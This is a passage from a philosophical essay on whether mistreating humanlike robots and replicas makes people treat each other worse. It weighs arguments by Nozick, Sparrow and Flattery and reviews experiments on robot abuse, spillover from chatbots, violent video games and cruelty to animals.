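Sweeney's answer to Levy also fits some machines better than others. Children who see a parent thump a crashed laptop do not conclude that they may thump people. To draw that conclusion from the treatment of robots, she says, they would have to see robots as like human beings in at least some respects. That condition is reasonable. Children don't see a laptop that way, but they might well see a replica of their own mother that way, particularly at the age of three or four.

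Sweeney also considers whether people could learn violence by practising on robots. In the debate about video games, Marcus Schulzke argued that pressing buttons on a controller doesn't teach anyone to shoot, just as playing *Guitar Hero* doesn't teach anyone to play the guitar. Sweeney admits that this defence is harder to make for robots, because kicking a robot is physically much like kicking a person. She imagines a robot built as a sparring partner for self-defence classes, and argues that a student who had only ever fought the robot would find a human opponent, with warm skin, sweat and blood, entirely different. She concedes that engineers might one day remove the physical differences, but thinks an emotional one would remain as long as the student believed that the robot could not feel pain.

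### Nozick's baseball bat

The best-known objection to carry-over predates social robots. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick discussed the idea that killing animals for fun is wrong only because it brutalises people and makes them likelier to kill each other. He compared this with hitting baseballs. Someone who enjoys it does not become more likely to hit people's heads with a bat, because he understands that heads are not baseballs. If animals don't count, Nozick argued, then a person who clearly distinguishes them from people, and acts on that distinction, should be no more likely than the batter to become dangerous to people. He allowed that only evidence could show whether such a spillover occurs, but he found it puzzling that it should occur in anyone able to draw distinctions and act on them.

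Nozick thought that animals count for something, and his puzzle arises only for people who deny it. For dogs, one can easily answer that beating a dog coarsens a man because he knows the dog suffers and beats it anyway, so he is practising real cruelty. A defender of replicas cannot give this answer, because the more firmly they insist that the Anna robot feels nothing, the more it resembles the baseball.

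Defenders of the argument can reply that a baseball doesn't beg, so the batter has no reluctance to overcome when he swings. On Flattery's mechanism, batting therefore has nothing to wear down. Nozick's example shows only that hitting things is harmless when they trigger no moral reaction. Someone who has to overcome such a reaction every time might still be harmed, even if he understands what the thing is.

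Nozick's wording also contains two conditions, that a person sees the line and that he keeps it in mind as he acts. The widower knows the difference between his robot and a woman, but he may not be thinking about it while he swings a poker in a rage. A technician who strikes the robot to test its sensors probably does have the difference in mind. So the same blow might be risky for him and harmless for her. If that is right, the argument supports a duty not to lash out at replicas in earnest, but gives much less reason to worry about calmly damaging them.

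A defender of Nozick can reply that people routinely keep such lines in mind without effort. An actor who slaps a colleague on stage every night doesn't have to remind himself not to slap people offstage. This is a good reply, and it puts the burden of proof back on whoever asserts the first premise. People can confuse a replica with a person in the heat of the moment, but that doesn't show that they will be any worse afterward.

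### Does the act have to stand for an act against a person?

In 2017 Robert Sparrow suggested, as Flattery quotes him, that using a robot to simulate rape can work as an "advertisement" for real rape only if the act refers to real rape. Flattery generalizes that doing something to a robot makes a person more likely to do it to a sentient being only if the first act represents the second in the person's mind, perhaps unconsciously. This principle leads to an objection to the argument, because people who smashed robots without thinking of human beings or animals would be in no danger of becoming worse.

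Flattery answers with a dilemma. People who aren't consciously thinking of sentient beings either represent them unconsciously or don't represent them at all. If they don't represent them at all, they are having moral reactions to what the robot does without doing so, and Flattery concludes that the principle is probably false. If seeing a humanlike figure automatically makes them represent a human being, then anyone who smashes such a figure meets Sparrow's condition, and the objection no longer applies.

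The first half of this reply draws its conclusion too quickly. Sparrow's condition concerns what changes a person's later conduct. If people react to robots without representing sentient beings, then reactions don't require representation, but it doesn't follow that suppressing those reactions makes anyone treat people worse, which is the point in dispute. Someone could consistently hold that people can wince at a battered robot without representing a sentient being, and that only those who do represent one become more dangerous.

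The second half is more convincing, and it fits replicas best. Perhaps a person can kick a four-legged robot without thinking of dogs, but it is much harder to see how the widower could hit something with Anna's face, while it spoke in her voice, without in some way thinking of her.

The word "advertisement" also suggests another reading, in which representation is public. A poster refers to a product regardless of what the person who pasted it up was thinking. If acts towards robots can have public meanings of this kind, then beating a replica of a woman depicts beating a woman to anyone who sees it. This reading fits Levy's worry about children better than Darling's worry about the agent, and like Levy's worry, it does not apply to a beating in secret.

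If representation does matter, it may also limit how far the effects spread. The widower's beatings represent violence against his wife, not against people in general. He might therefore be most dangerous to the next woman he lives with and pose little risk to his colleagues.

### What a convincing duplicate changes

Anderson thought that resemblance strengthens the argument. It plausibly strengthens the first link in Flattery's mechanism, since a better likeness should trigger stronger reactions. But stronger reactions are also harder to override. Most people who could kick a box on wheels could not bring themselves to beat a replica of a crying woman. So a better likeness might do more damage to each person who attacks it while reducing the number of people who do. Those people may also have been callous to begin with, which would make it hard to tell whether the beatings had changed them.

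A convincing likeness weakens the two objections that depend on knowledge. The batter never has to remind himself that the ball is not a head, whereas the widower has to keep in mind a fact that everything he sees and hears contradicts. People may also become unsure whether a replica feels anything. Sweeney limits her claims to present circumstances, in which people generally do not believe that robots feel pain, and says the case would need reassessment if that changed. Danaher thinks it should change for a good enough robot. He argues that behaviour is our best evidence of what others feel, so if a robot behaves as though it can suffer and no other behaviour counts against this, people should treat it as having moral standing. Someone can be unsure whether a robot suffers without accepting Danaher's argument. A man who beats a robot while half believing that it suffers is much closer to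 ordinary cruelty than a man who is certain that it doesn't, even if the robot feels nothing in either case.

Someone could also mistake a human being for a convincing replica, whereas nobody confuses a baseball with a head.

Suppose replicas are common in a city, and people who want to hit something pick one out on the street. One in every thousand figures they take for replicas is in fact a human being, a rate invented here to show how the risk grows. If the chances are independent, the probability of having attacked at least one human being after n attacks is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 9.5% after a hundred attacks. Someone who attacks one figure a day reaches about 31% within a year and passes 50% with the 693rd attack.

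The risk is greater across the city as a whole than for any single attacker. If a thousand people each attack one figure, each has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking a human being and can truthfully say that the figure was almost certainly a machine. Together they will attack one human being on average, and the chance that they attack at least one is about 63%.

The chance that an apparent replica is a human being gives people a reason not to attack it, whether or not cruelty to replicas carries over to people. They owe this duty to the human being who may be standing in front of them. She could resent the attack, and telling her that 999 out of 1,000 such figures feel nothing would be no defence. If the figure turns out to be a machine, the attacker may have wronged nobody, but he has still been reckless, like a driver who goes through a red light and happens to hit no one.

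The duty applies from the first blow, because it doesn't depend on habits that take time to form. It binds even someone whose character can't get better or worse, and it doesn't rely on a psychological theory. But it lasts only as long as there is doubt about whether the figure is human. Suppose a scanner correctly recognises every replica but mistakes one human being in a thousand for a machine. If a figure has a one in a thousand chance of being human before the scan, that chance falls to about one in a million once the scanner classes it as a machine. Someone who could use such a scanner and didn't would have little excuse. Once the scanner had classed the figure as a machine, this reason for holding back would be largely gone, even if the figure cried out as convincingly as before.

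The duty has almost no effect in the case of the Anna robot. The widower bought the robot himself and buried his wife, so he knows the robot is not her. He could confuse the robot with a person only in unusual circumstances, for instance if Anna's sister, who looks like her, were staying in the house and he met her in a dark hallway.

His neighbours hear what sounds like a woman begging through the wall, but unlike him, they cannot see her. The first time, they call the police, who find a robot. If nearly all the screams in the building come from replicas, the neighbours will reasonably stop calling, and one night they may ignore a human being. Their sympathy need not have weakened. They would still run to help if they thought someone was in pain, but a scream no longer gives them much reason to think so.

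## How people react when a humanlike machine is mistreated

A premise of the carry-over argument is that people who mistreat a lifelike machine feel some reluctance and have to override it. Researchers have tested this by asking volunteers to shock, smash or switch off machines, or to watch others abuse them. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) define robot abuse as treatment of robots that resembles human aggression against people, from insults and blows to deliberate destruction. The experiments record what people feel and do at the time, but not how they treat other people afterwards.

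### Electric shocks

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University to give a stranger an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time. The stranger was an actor who received no shocks, but the volunteers didn't know that. In one version, 65% of volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts while the actor screamed in protest.

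In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu (2008) repeated a version of Milgram's experiment with a robot in place of the actor. Twenty students and employees of the technical university in Eindhoven taught the robot word combinations and gave it a shock for each mistake. The robot could show emotions on its face, and its arms shook harder as the voltage rose. It said the shocks hurt and begged the volunteers to stop. If a volunteer wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to go on. All twenty went to 450 volts. When Milgram ran that version with an actor, 40% of the volunteers went that far, and the average final shock was 315 volts.

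Bartneck and Hu conclude that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing other people. They are probably right, although they compared twenty people in the Netherlands with Americans whom Milgram had tested decades earlier. Their result also counts against any theory that people respond to a pleading robot just as they would to a pleading person. But everyone reached the top of the scale, so the final voltage can't distinguish a volunteer who felt nothing from one who hated doing it. Bartneck and Hu say that the volunteers showed compassion for the robot but still gave in to the experimenter.

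An experiment at University College London had already measured the discomfort. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, seated 34 people in a room with life-sized images projected around them. The learner was a computer-generated woman of about thirty. All the participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real, and she did not look realistic enough to fool anyone. Twenty-three participants saw and heard her throughout. She showed growing discomfort, shouted that she wanted to stop, then slumped forward and fell silent. The other eleven met her briefly and then received only her answers, as text.

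All eleven people in the text group gave all twenty shocks. Of the 23 who could see her, seventeen gave all twenty, three stopped after nineteen, when she seemed to have lost consciousness, and three stopped earlier. Twelve of the 23 said they had wanted to stop at some point, compared with one of the eleven. Their average heart rate rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 78 by the end of the session.

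The best evidence of reluctance comes from a moment near the end when the woman stared at the volunteers without answering. Under the rules, silence counted as a mistake, so they should have said "Incorrect" and pressed the button. People who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before doing so, compared with seven seconds in the text group, and eight of them read the question out again. Two volunteers later admitted they had stressed the right answers earlier to help her.

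So people can be reluctant to hurt something even when they are certain that it can't be hurt, as Flattery's mechanism requires. Still, some volunteers said they could carry on only by continually reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening, so this belief helped them act despite their discomfort. Sweeney could reasonably take this as a sign that people keep track of the difference between a character and a person even under stress.

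The experiment doesn't show which feature of the woman produced the discomfort, because her face, voice and protests were all absent for the text group. Slater and colleagues also excluded a volunteer who quit after only five shocks from their analysis. Including that person would raise the number who stopped early from six out of 23 to seven out of 24.

### Switching off a robot that begs

Ending a machine's existence can trouble people even without violence. *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which people played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. The robot gave some players clever advice and others poor advice, and it was either polite or pushy. The instructions warned that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever.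 When the experimenter told the players over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, the robot begged them not to, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

The players were free to leave the robot on, and nobody pressed them any further, but all 38 people in the analysis switched it off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds to do so if the robot had been clever and polite, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. Bartneck and colleagues infer that the clever, polite robot seemed more alive. Each group had only eight to eleven people, so they ask readers to treat the results with great care.

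Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) gave people more of a choice in a larger experiment, reported in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* They had 85 people, nearly all students, plan a week and play a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. It chatted and joked with half of them and was strictly businesslike with the rest. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. In half the sessions, the robot pleaded with them not to and said it was scared.

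Fourteen people left the robot on, and people were more likely to do so if it had objected. The 2007 experiment may therefore have made people look more willing to switch a robot off than they were, because its players were told to do it rather than given the option. Still, most people in the later experiment switched the robot off. They rated the strength of their scruples at an average of 39 on a scale from 1 to 101, though the answers varied widely.

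Horstmann and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that people hesitated longest when the robot that objected was businesslike rather than chatty. The researchers suggest that an emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the machine. If so, some of the delay was puzzlement rather than pity, and the same could be true of the longer delays in 2007. A player might take half a minute to switch off a clever robot out of pity or curiosity about what it will say next.

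### Hammers and mallets

Bartneck and Hu worried that some of their volunteers would have gone further than 450 volts, so they ran a second experiment with a harsher task. Twenty-five design students each used a flashlight for three minutes to guide a small crawling robot that moved towards light. A computer then announced that the robot was not intelligent enough. The experimenter handed the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot so that it would not pass on its genes to the next generation.

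The students did as they were told. They hit robots that were bad at following the light about three times as often as robots that were good at it. Several were unhappy about it, and one protested that the robot was innocent. But the number of blows was a bad measure of cruelty. It did not correlate with the number of pieces the robot broke into, since one hard, accurate blow can do more damage than many light taps. Bartneck and Hu suggest that a student who thought the robot was alive might have struck hard to spare it suffering. The students may also have gone easier on the better robots because they looked more expensive. A faulty camera recorded no sound for two thirds of the sessions, so the researchers could not measure how long the students had hesitated.

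Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, measured hesitation and tried to find out whether sympathy caused it. They asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, an insect-like toy, and then hit it with a mallet. Some people first read that the toy was called Frank, that he was friendly and easily distracted, and that his favourite colour was red. Others read that "this object" had once got out of the building and behaved oddly ever since. A third group read nothing.

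People hesitated for an average of 3.5 seconds if they were given no story, 5.4 seconds if they had read about Frank, and 6.1 seconds if they had read about the escape. Whether the toy was moving made no significant difference overall. Darling and colleagues gave everyone a standard empathy questionnaire. Those who scored high on concern for others hesitated for an average of 6.4 seconds, and those who scored low for 3.6. This is some evidence that people hesitated out of sympathy, because a wish to avoid breaking valuable equipment should not depend on how compassionate someone is.

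The differences between the story groups and the group without a story only just reached statistical significance, and the delays lasted only seconds. Still, any effect from a few sentences about a plastic bug is striking. A replica of a dead woman has a far richer story, which the people around it already know. If stories increase reluctance, the widower should find the Anna robot harder to hit than a new humanoid, although nobody in these experiments had years of memories attached to the machine.

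### Watching someone else do it

An experimenter who hands someone a mallet puts pressure on them to use it, a problem that studies of spectators avoid. Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* describes one such study by Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues, who showed forty volunteers clips of Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot that purred and babbled when someone was kind to it and cried and choked when someone abused it. The volunteers became physically agitated during the abuse and reported negative feelings afterwards, so a robot doesn't need to look human for people to react this way.

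Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues then used brain scans to compare people's reactions to the mistreatment of Pleo and of a human being. Horstmann and colleagues stress that both kinds of clip produced similar patterns of activity in regions involved in emotion. Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, cite the same work as finding different responses to violence against humans and against robots. Both findings can be true because the same regions can respond to both kinds of violence, but differently.

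Other measurements of brain activity also suggest a partial overlap. In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) recorded electrical brain activity in fifteen adults as they looked at pictures of human and robot hands, some in painful situations such as a knife cutting a finger. A later part of the brain's response was stronger for painful pictures than for painless ones with both kinds of hand. An earlier part increased only for human hands, but that contrast fell just short of statistical significance.

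Chin and colleagues showed 39 adults a wider range of pictures, with many kinds of human and robot faces, some of which a needle appeared to pierce. They measured blood flow in the front of the brain and found no significant difference between responses to human and robot pain, even though participants rated the two differently. The brain may still respond differently to each, because a study this small can easily miss a real difference and the method covered only part of the brain.

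It remains unclear whether kinder people react more strongly. Darling and colleagues found that reactions were linked to concern for others but not to a tendency to identify with fictional characters. According to their summary of Rosenthal-von der Pütten's study, that tendency did predict reactions to videos. Riek, Rabinowitch and colleagues (2009) found in *Empathizing with robots* that a person's general capacity for empathy did not predict how they felt about mistreated robots. Darling and colleagues suggest that imagination may matter more when people watch a robot on a screen, and compassion more when the robot is physically present. For now, nobody can safely infer from someone's indifference to a mistreated robot that they lack sympathy for people.

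### Whether a human likeness increases concern

In an online experiment, Riek and colleagues showed 120 people thirty-second clips of four robots being mistreated. According to *Feeling with a robot*, a later paper on the same subject, people in the clips shouted at or pushed the robots, which ranged from a robot vacuum cleaner to an adult-sized android called Alice. Viewers said how sorry they felt for each robot and which one they would save in an earthquake. They felt sorrier for the robots that looked more human.

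A more recent experiment, reported in *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), partly confirms this. Each of 201 people recruited online watched one of three videos, about 35 seconds long. In the first, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot. In the second, people laughed as they kicked and pushed a two-legged robot, and in the third, people did the same to a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. Viewers of the two-legged robot and the humanoid reported significantly more anger than viewers of the spider. The difference was a little over half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

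However, the videos differed in more than the robots' shape. Nobody laughs in the description of the spider video, but the people kicking the other robots laughed, so viewers may have been angry at the mockery. The amount of damage can't explain the result, because the spider was damaged the most and provoked the least anger. The humanoid provoked no more anger than the two-legged machine, and viewers did not rate it as significantly more human, so we can't learn much from the experiment about how people react to a very close likeness.

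Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, avoided the problem of mismatched videos by showing the same abuse of a human and a robot. Participants watched sixteen clips and rated how acceptable each action was. Their moral judgements did not differ significantly between the human and the robot. This seems surprising given that all twenty volunteers in the shock experiment gave a robot 450 volts, but people may condemn an act on a screen and still perform it when a researcher in the room insists. Milgram's own volunteers showed that obedience is weak evidence of approval.

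A very close likeness might even reduce sympathy. Many people feel uneasy at something that looks almost but not quite human, an effect called the "uncanny valley". *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*, a review of the research, reports that the usual effect seems to reverse for an android nearly identical to a human. Its wording, that such a robot is "perceived less empathetic", is ambiguous. It could mean that people feel less for the robot or that they think it feels less for others. Riek's viewers showed no such reversal, although the most humanlike robot they saw was an android.

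None of the machines in these experiments copied a person the participants knew. Yang's humanoid is shaped like a human but doesn't have a real person's face, and most of the others were toys or small robots. Applying these results to the Anna robot is a large extrapolation. Anna's son might feel far more than any of these volunteers did, and a stranger who found the robot eerie might feel less.

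### What people object to

Yang and colleagues also asked viewers to explain their reactions. Many felt bad for the robot while insisting that it could not feel anything. One viewer called the treatment morally acceptable but said it had hurt to watch, for reasons they could not explain. Slater's volunteers showed the same combination of feeling and belief, but in Yang's study no experimenter was pressing anyone to continue.

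Viewers of the more humanlike machines often criticised the people kicking them. One said such behaviour shows a person's "inner bully", which is close to the expressive claim. Another asked whether someone who would bully a machine would also bully a child, which is the idea of carry-over. Many people therefore arrive on their own at indirect arguments like Kant's. This makes the arguments easier to explain to the public, but it is not evidence that kicking robots makes anyone more dangerous.

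Yang and colleagues argue that human likeness determines whether people extend moral concern to a robot, while moral outlook shapes how they reason about it. They divided viewers into two groups by how strongly the viewers ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. The group with the stronger preference for care and fairness tended to write about the future, for example by supporting legal protection if robots became sentient, while the other group tended to write about decency and property. The researchers drew these contrasts from their own reading of the written answers. Both groups criticised the abusers' character, and their anger rose with the robots' human likeness in much the same way, with no significant interaction between outlook and robot type.

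People seem to object to some kinds of mistreatment much more than others. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 American adults to rate actions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Being consistently rude and insulting to a voice assistant scored 2.82. Two other actions scored above the midpoint of 4: deleting an AI companion that says it has developed feelings and asks not to be "killed" (4.75), and an organisation shutting down a system that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing (5.24).

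Eriksson and colleagues call it a paradox that people want to be polite to AI systems but accept ending them. These views are less paradoxical if people were judging the user's conduct rather than considering the machine's interests. Insults look spiteful whether or not anyone is hurt, whereas deleting a program can be a practical decision. Kant similarly allowed people to kill animals painlessly but not to torment them. The survey can't confirm this reading, though, because participants could describe each action only as risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or a threat to accountability, and not as cruel. Each participant saw a random selection of actions, so only about seventy people rated each one.

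Beliefs about experience also affect moral concern. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) gave 2,702 people short descriptions of an AI system as sentient, autonomous, both or neither. Describing it as sentient increased people's moral consideration for AI more than describing it as autonomous did. This qualifies Flattery's claim that moral reactions are not very sensitive to beliefs about sentience. People may wince at a blow almost automatically, but their considered judgements about what a machine is owed depend more on whether they think it can feel. Reading a description is very different from hearing a familiar voice cry out, so a convincing replica could shift the balance between automatic reactions and considered judgements.

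### Abuse that nobody ordered

The volunteers who shocked and smashed robots did so because a researcher asked them to. Most were students or university staff, they met an unfamiliar machine once, and they had reason to trust that the task served some purpose. These excuses don't apply to the widower or to the people in Yang's videos, which came from public websites. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* notes that people often abuse robots that have not threatened or provoked them. Human likeness usually makes spectators more concerned, but it does not stop everyone from kicking a humanoid for fun.

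The experiments suggest that someone who laughs while kicking a robot may still feel reluctant. In the recordings that Bartneck and Hu could use, almost all the students giggled or laughed around the time they destroyed their robots, and some of Slater's volunteers giggled when the virtual woman protested. Bartneck and Hu compare this laughter with that of one of Milgram's volunteers, who described his own as "a sheer reaction to a totally impossible situation". That man believed he was hurting someone and felt unable to stop.

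People who choose to attack a robot are not trapped in that way, so they may well be laughing simply because they enjoy it. This difference matters for the carry-over argument because repeated abuse could wear down the unease of someone who laughs to cover it. A person who feels nothing for the machine has no such unease to lose, and if something is wrong with him, kicking the robot may have revealed it without making it worse.

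## Whether mistreating machines makes people treat each other worse

The carry-over argument claims that mistreating machines causes people to treat each other worse. Showing that men who beat robots also tend to hit people wouldn't prove this, because a violent man may do both. To test the claim directly, we would have to compare the widower after fifty evenings with the poker to the same man if he had spent those evenings differently. Nobody can observe both, so researchers have to compare groups. The comparison is fair only if researchers randomly choose who mistreats the machine, since otherwise the groups may have differed from the start.

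There are three competing accounts of how mistreating machines is related to mistreating people. One is that a common trait, such as callousness, causes both. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) describes a study by Strait and colleagues in which people who abused robots online were also more abusive in their tweets generally. Strait and colleagues attributed this to some people being more antisocial than others. If they are right, taking the robots away would not protect people from abuse.

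Another account is desensitisation, the gradual weakening of moral reactions that Flattery described. The third is relief, in which someone who takes out his anger on a machine has less left for other people. Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, contrast relief with what they call practice, where doing something to an AI system makes a person do more of it to people. Practice is broader than desensitisation, because a boy could pick up the habit of barking orders from talking to a smart speaker without becoming less sympathetic.

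An experiment that randomly assigned people to mistreat a machine could help distinguish these explanations. If mistreating the machine desensitised people or gave them practice in cruelty, they would treat others worse afterwards. If it relieved their aggression, they would treat others better. If a common trait explained both kinds of mistreatment, their treatment of others would not change. An average effect of zero would be hard to interpret, though, because abusing the machine might calm some people and make others more callous.

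### Experiments with chatbots and game-playing bots

Flattery wrote in 2023 that he knew of no study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat each other badly. That still seems true of robots with bodies, but one experiment with chatbots comes close to showing such an effect.

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, recruited 200 American supervisors online and had them work with ChatGPT on a public statement about a faulty toy and on a related ethical dilemma. They randomly told each person to praise the chatbot's answers, get angry at it, blame it and say it should be ashamed, or stay neutral. Each supervisor then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten a critical test on a new product. Two raters who did not know which group each supervisor was in scored 151 of these emails from 1 to 5.

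The people who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it (average scores of 2.08 and 1.21) and expressed more disappointment (2.78 and 1.61). If the groups were of similar size, the gap in hostility is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is very large for such a brief task.

Bernays and colleagues conclude that people became more hostile after blaming the chatbot. But they report no difference between the blame group and the neutral group, so the result fits equally well with praise having made people gentler. They also report no increase in hostility among people who had been angry at ChatGPT, which is surprising if mistreating a chatbot makes people more hostile. And the two tasks were very similar. Someone who has just spent several minutes reproaching a chatbot for poor work has the right phrases ready when Jamie admits to poor work. That could explain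 a sharp email without any loss of sympathy, and the effect might wear off within hours.

Other experiments have more participants but do not test mistreatment. Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, asked people to work with a partner for two and a half minutes on a funny caption for a photograph. The partner was always the language model GPT-4, but half the participants thought it was a person called Alex. They then rated a caption supposedly written by someone else, "Im bearly full!" Those who knew they had worked with an AI rated it 0.21 to 0.24 standard deviations lower across two studies with 1,261 participants in total.

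Participants had been more demanding towards the AI than towards Alex, but not significantly less polite. So the experiment shows an effect of believing that one's partner is a machine, not an effect of abusing it. It also had no group without a partner, so working with an AI may have made people harsher, or a few pleasant minutes with Alex may have made them kinder to the next stranger.

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, measured behaviour that affected a real person. They had 4,171 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect. Participants first played ten rounds with a partner described as either a bot or a human, though a program made the partner's choices either way. They then played ten rounds with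 another participant.

People who thought they had played with a bot cooperated less with the human they played with next. The odds ratio was 0.48 in the first study and 0.74 in the second. A ratio of 0.74 lowers a 50% chance of cooperating in a given round to about 43%. The second result is more trustworthy. In the first study, people who had played with a bot were more likely to suspect that their next partner was not real either, so Harrell and Traeger changed the pairings.

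The second study also suggests that people later cooperated less partly because they had felt less empathy for a partner they believed to be a bot. But the researchers measured empathy before the game began, so nothing the players did to the bot can have lowered it.

One result counts slightly against desensitisation. Players exploited partners who always cooperated more when they were bots than when they were supposedly human. Yet players whose first partner always cooperated went on to cooperate more with the next person than players whose first partner chose at random, and the difference was about the same whether that first partner was a bot or a supposed human. If exploiting a defenceless partner coarsened people, one might have expected them to cooperate less afterwards, though the partner's good example may have outweighed any coarsening.

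Two further lines of research concern how machines affect people. Longoni (2025) reports that people who feel an AI system has treated them unfairly become less willing to punish unfair humans. Kim and McGill ran five main experiments on chatbots and humanoid robots that seem to have feelings, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, summarise the finding as assimilation, in which people's view of humans moves closer to their view of machines. Real people then seem less human, and observers tolerate mistreatment of them more. If this holds for replicas, the Anna robot could do some harm even in a house where everybody is kind to it, and a duty not to beat it would not prevent that harm.

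Nearly all of these experiments measured conduct within minutes. Gu and colleagues, who collected the evidence under the name "norm leakage", say that nobody yet knows how long the effects last or how large they are outside the laboratory. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a chatbot argued with 53 people about how immoral certain acts were, their judgements were still different two weeks later. But that chatbot was trying to persuade them, whereas a robot that begs for mercy is, if anything, arguing against cruelty.

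### Children and voice assistants

Some evidence supports Levy's worry about children. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an animated character on a tablet taught 22 children aged five to ten to say "bungo" whenever it spoke too slowly. Then a second character, a parent and an unfamiliar researcher slowed their speech in turn.

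The children did carry the habit over to people, but selectively. In the laboratory, 68% of them said "bungo" to their parent, and 55% did so later at home. They used the word warmly with their parents, and the University of Washington (2021) described it as an inside joke about acting like a robot. Only 18% said it to the researcher, and the children often waited patiently for her to finish.

This suggests that children can pick up a way of talking from a machine and still judge who will enjoy it. That is mildly reassuring, but "bungo" is an inoffensive nonsense word. A child who has learned to shout at a machine may be less careful about whom they shout at, especially when shouting works.

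Guingrich and Graziano cite a study by Garg and Sengupta, who followed 18 families with voice assistants for an average of 58 weeks. Some children gave commands in a loud, aggressive tone, which often carried over into their conversations with family and friends. One father said that if he didn't listen, his son would start shouting, as though he would respond the way Google did. This is closer to what Levy feared, but young children shout at their parents anyway, and the study had no comparison group of families without an assistant.

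From such evidence, Guingrich and Graziano conclude that mistreating machines is more likely to be practice for mistreating people than to relieve the urge to do so, though they admit that the findings are limited and sometimes indirect. They overstate the evidence in one place by listing the "bungo" experiment, which involved no aggression, among studies suggesting that aggression towards assistants increases aggression towards people.

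Lima and Morisseau are more sceptical. They point out that companies don't publish their customers' conversations, so nobody knows how often people insult their assistants or what they mean by it. Some users are plainly playing. Lima and Morisseau cite De Angeli and Brahnam, who found that insults were far more frequent and aggressive in conversations with a chatbot called Jabberwacky than in conversations between people. De Angeli and Brahnam concluded that users knew their words were harmless. Nozick would have predicted this, although text on a screen is much easier to dismiss than a voice one used to hear every morning.

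### Violent video games

Direct evidence is scarce, so both sides of the debate about robots cite research on video games, in which millions of people attack human figures that feel nothing. In 2020 the American Psychological Association reaffirmed that violent games have a small, reliable association with aggressive outcomes such as yelling and pushing. It also said there was not enough evidence to conclude that the games cause violent behaviour, and warned against blaming them for violence.

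Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give different estimates of the association between violent games and aggressive behaviour. In 2010 the psychologist Craig Anderson and colleagues put the correlation at about 0.19. In 2015 Christopher Ferguson analysed studies of children and teenagers and found a correlation of 0.06, which would account for less than half a percent of the variation in aggression. When Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed the 2010 data in 2017, they found signs that experiments with null results had gone unpublished. After they corrected for this, the estimated effect on aggressive behaviour in experiments was very small.

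Studies that follow the same young people over time are more relevant to carry-over because they can account for how aggressive someone already was. In 2018 Anna Prescott and colleagues combined 24 such studies with more than 17,000 participants. Violent play predicted a later increase in physical aggression, with a standardised coefficient of about 0.08 after adjusting for other known differences. This is some evidence that a common trait does not explain the whole link, although unmeasured differences between families could still be responsible.

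Studies that fixed their analysis in advance have tended to find no link between violent games and aggression. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein (2019) surveyed about a thousand British teenagers and their carers, and found no link between violent games and the carers' reports of aggression. In a preregistered experiment by Hilgard and colleagues (2019) with 275 male students, the violence of the game had no detectable effect on how aggressively the students then behaved. Simone Kühn and colleagues (2019) had adults play either the violent game *Grand Theft Auto V* or a peaceful one every day for two months, and found no significant change in aggression or empathy. That experiment was small, but it comes closest to testing the effects of habitual play.

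These results count against any general claim that attacking human likenesses makes people dangerous. They are weaker evidence about the Anna robot, because a player presses buttons to hit a stranger, who is usually armed, whereas the widower swings a real poker at a familiar face that pleads with him. Someone who expects mistreating replicas to make people treat each other worse can accept the null results for games, but then has to show which of these differences matters.

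### Cruelty to animals

People who are cruel to animals are much more likely than others to be violent to people. In 1999 Arnold Arluke and colleagues compared 153 people prosecuted for animal abuse in Massachusetts with 153 of their neighbours of the same sex and similar age. About 37% of the abusers had a record of violent crime, compared with 7% of the neighbours.

Arluke and colleagues checked the dates of the offences and found that animal abuse was no more likely to come before the others than after them. This counts against the common view that such figures show violent offenders starting with animals and moving on to people, like the boy in the Hogarth engravings that Kant described. The abusers were also more likely to have committed property and drug crimes. Hurting animals seems unlikely to train people to steal, so a general tendency to break rules explains the pattern better.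 In a 2013 meta-analysis, Glenn Walters similarly found that cruelty to animals was linked about as closely to non-violent offending as to violent offending.

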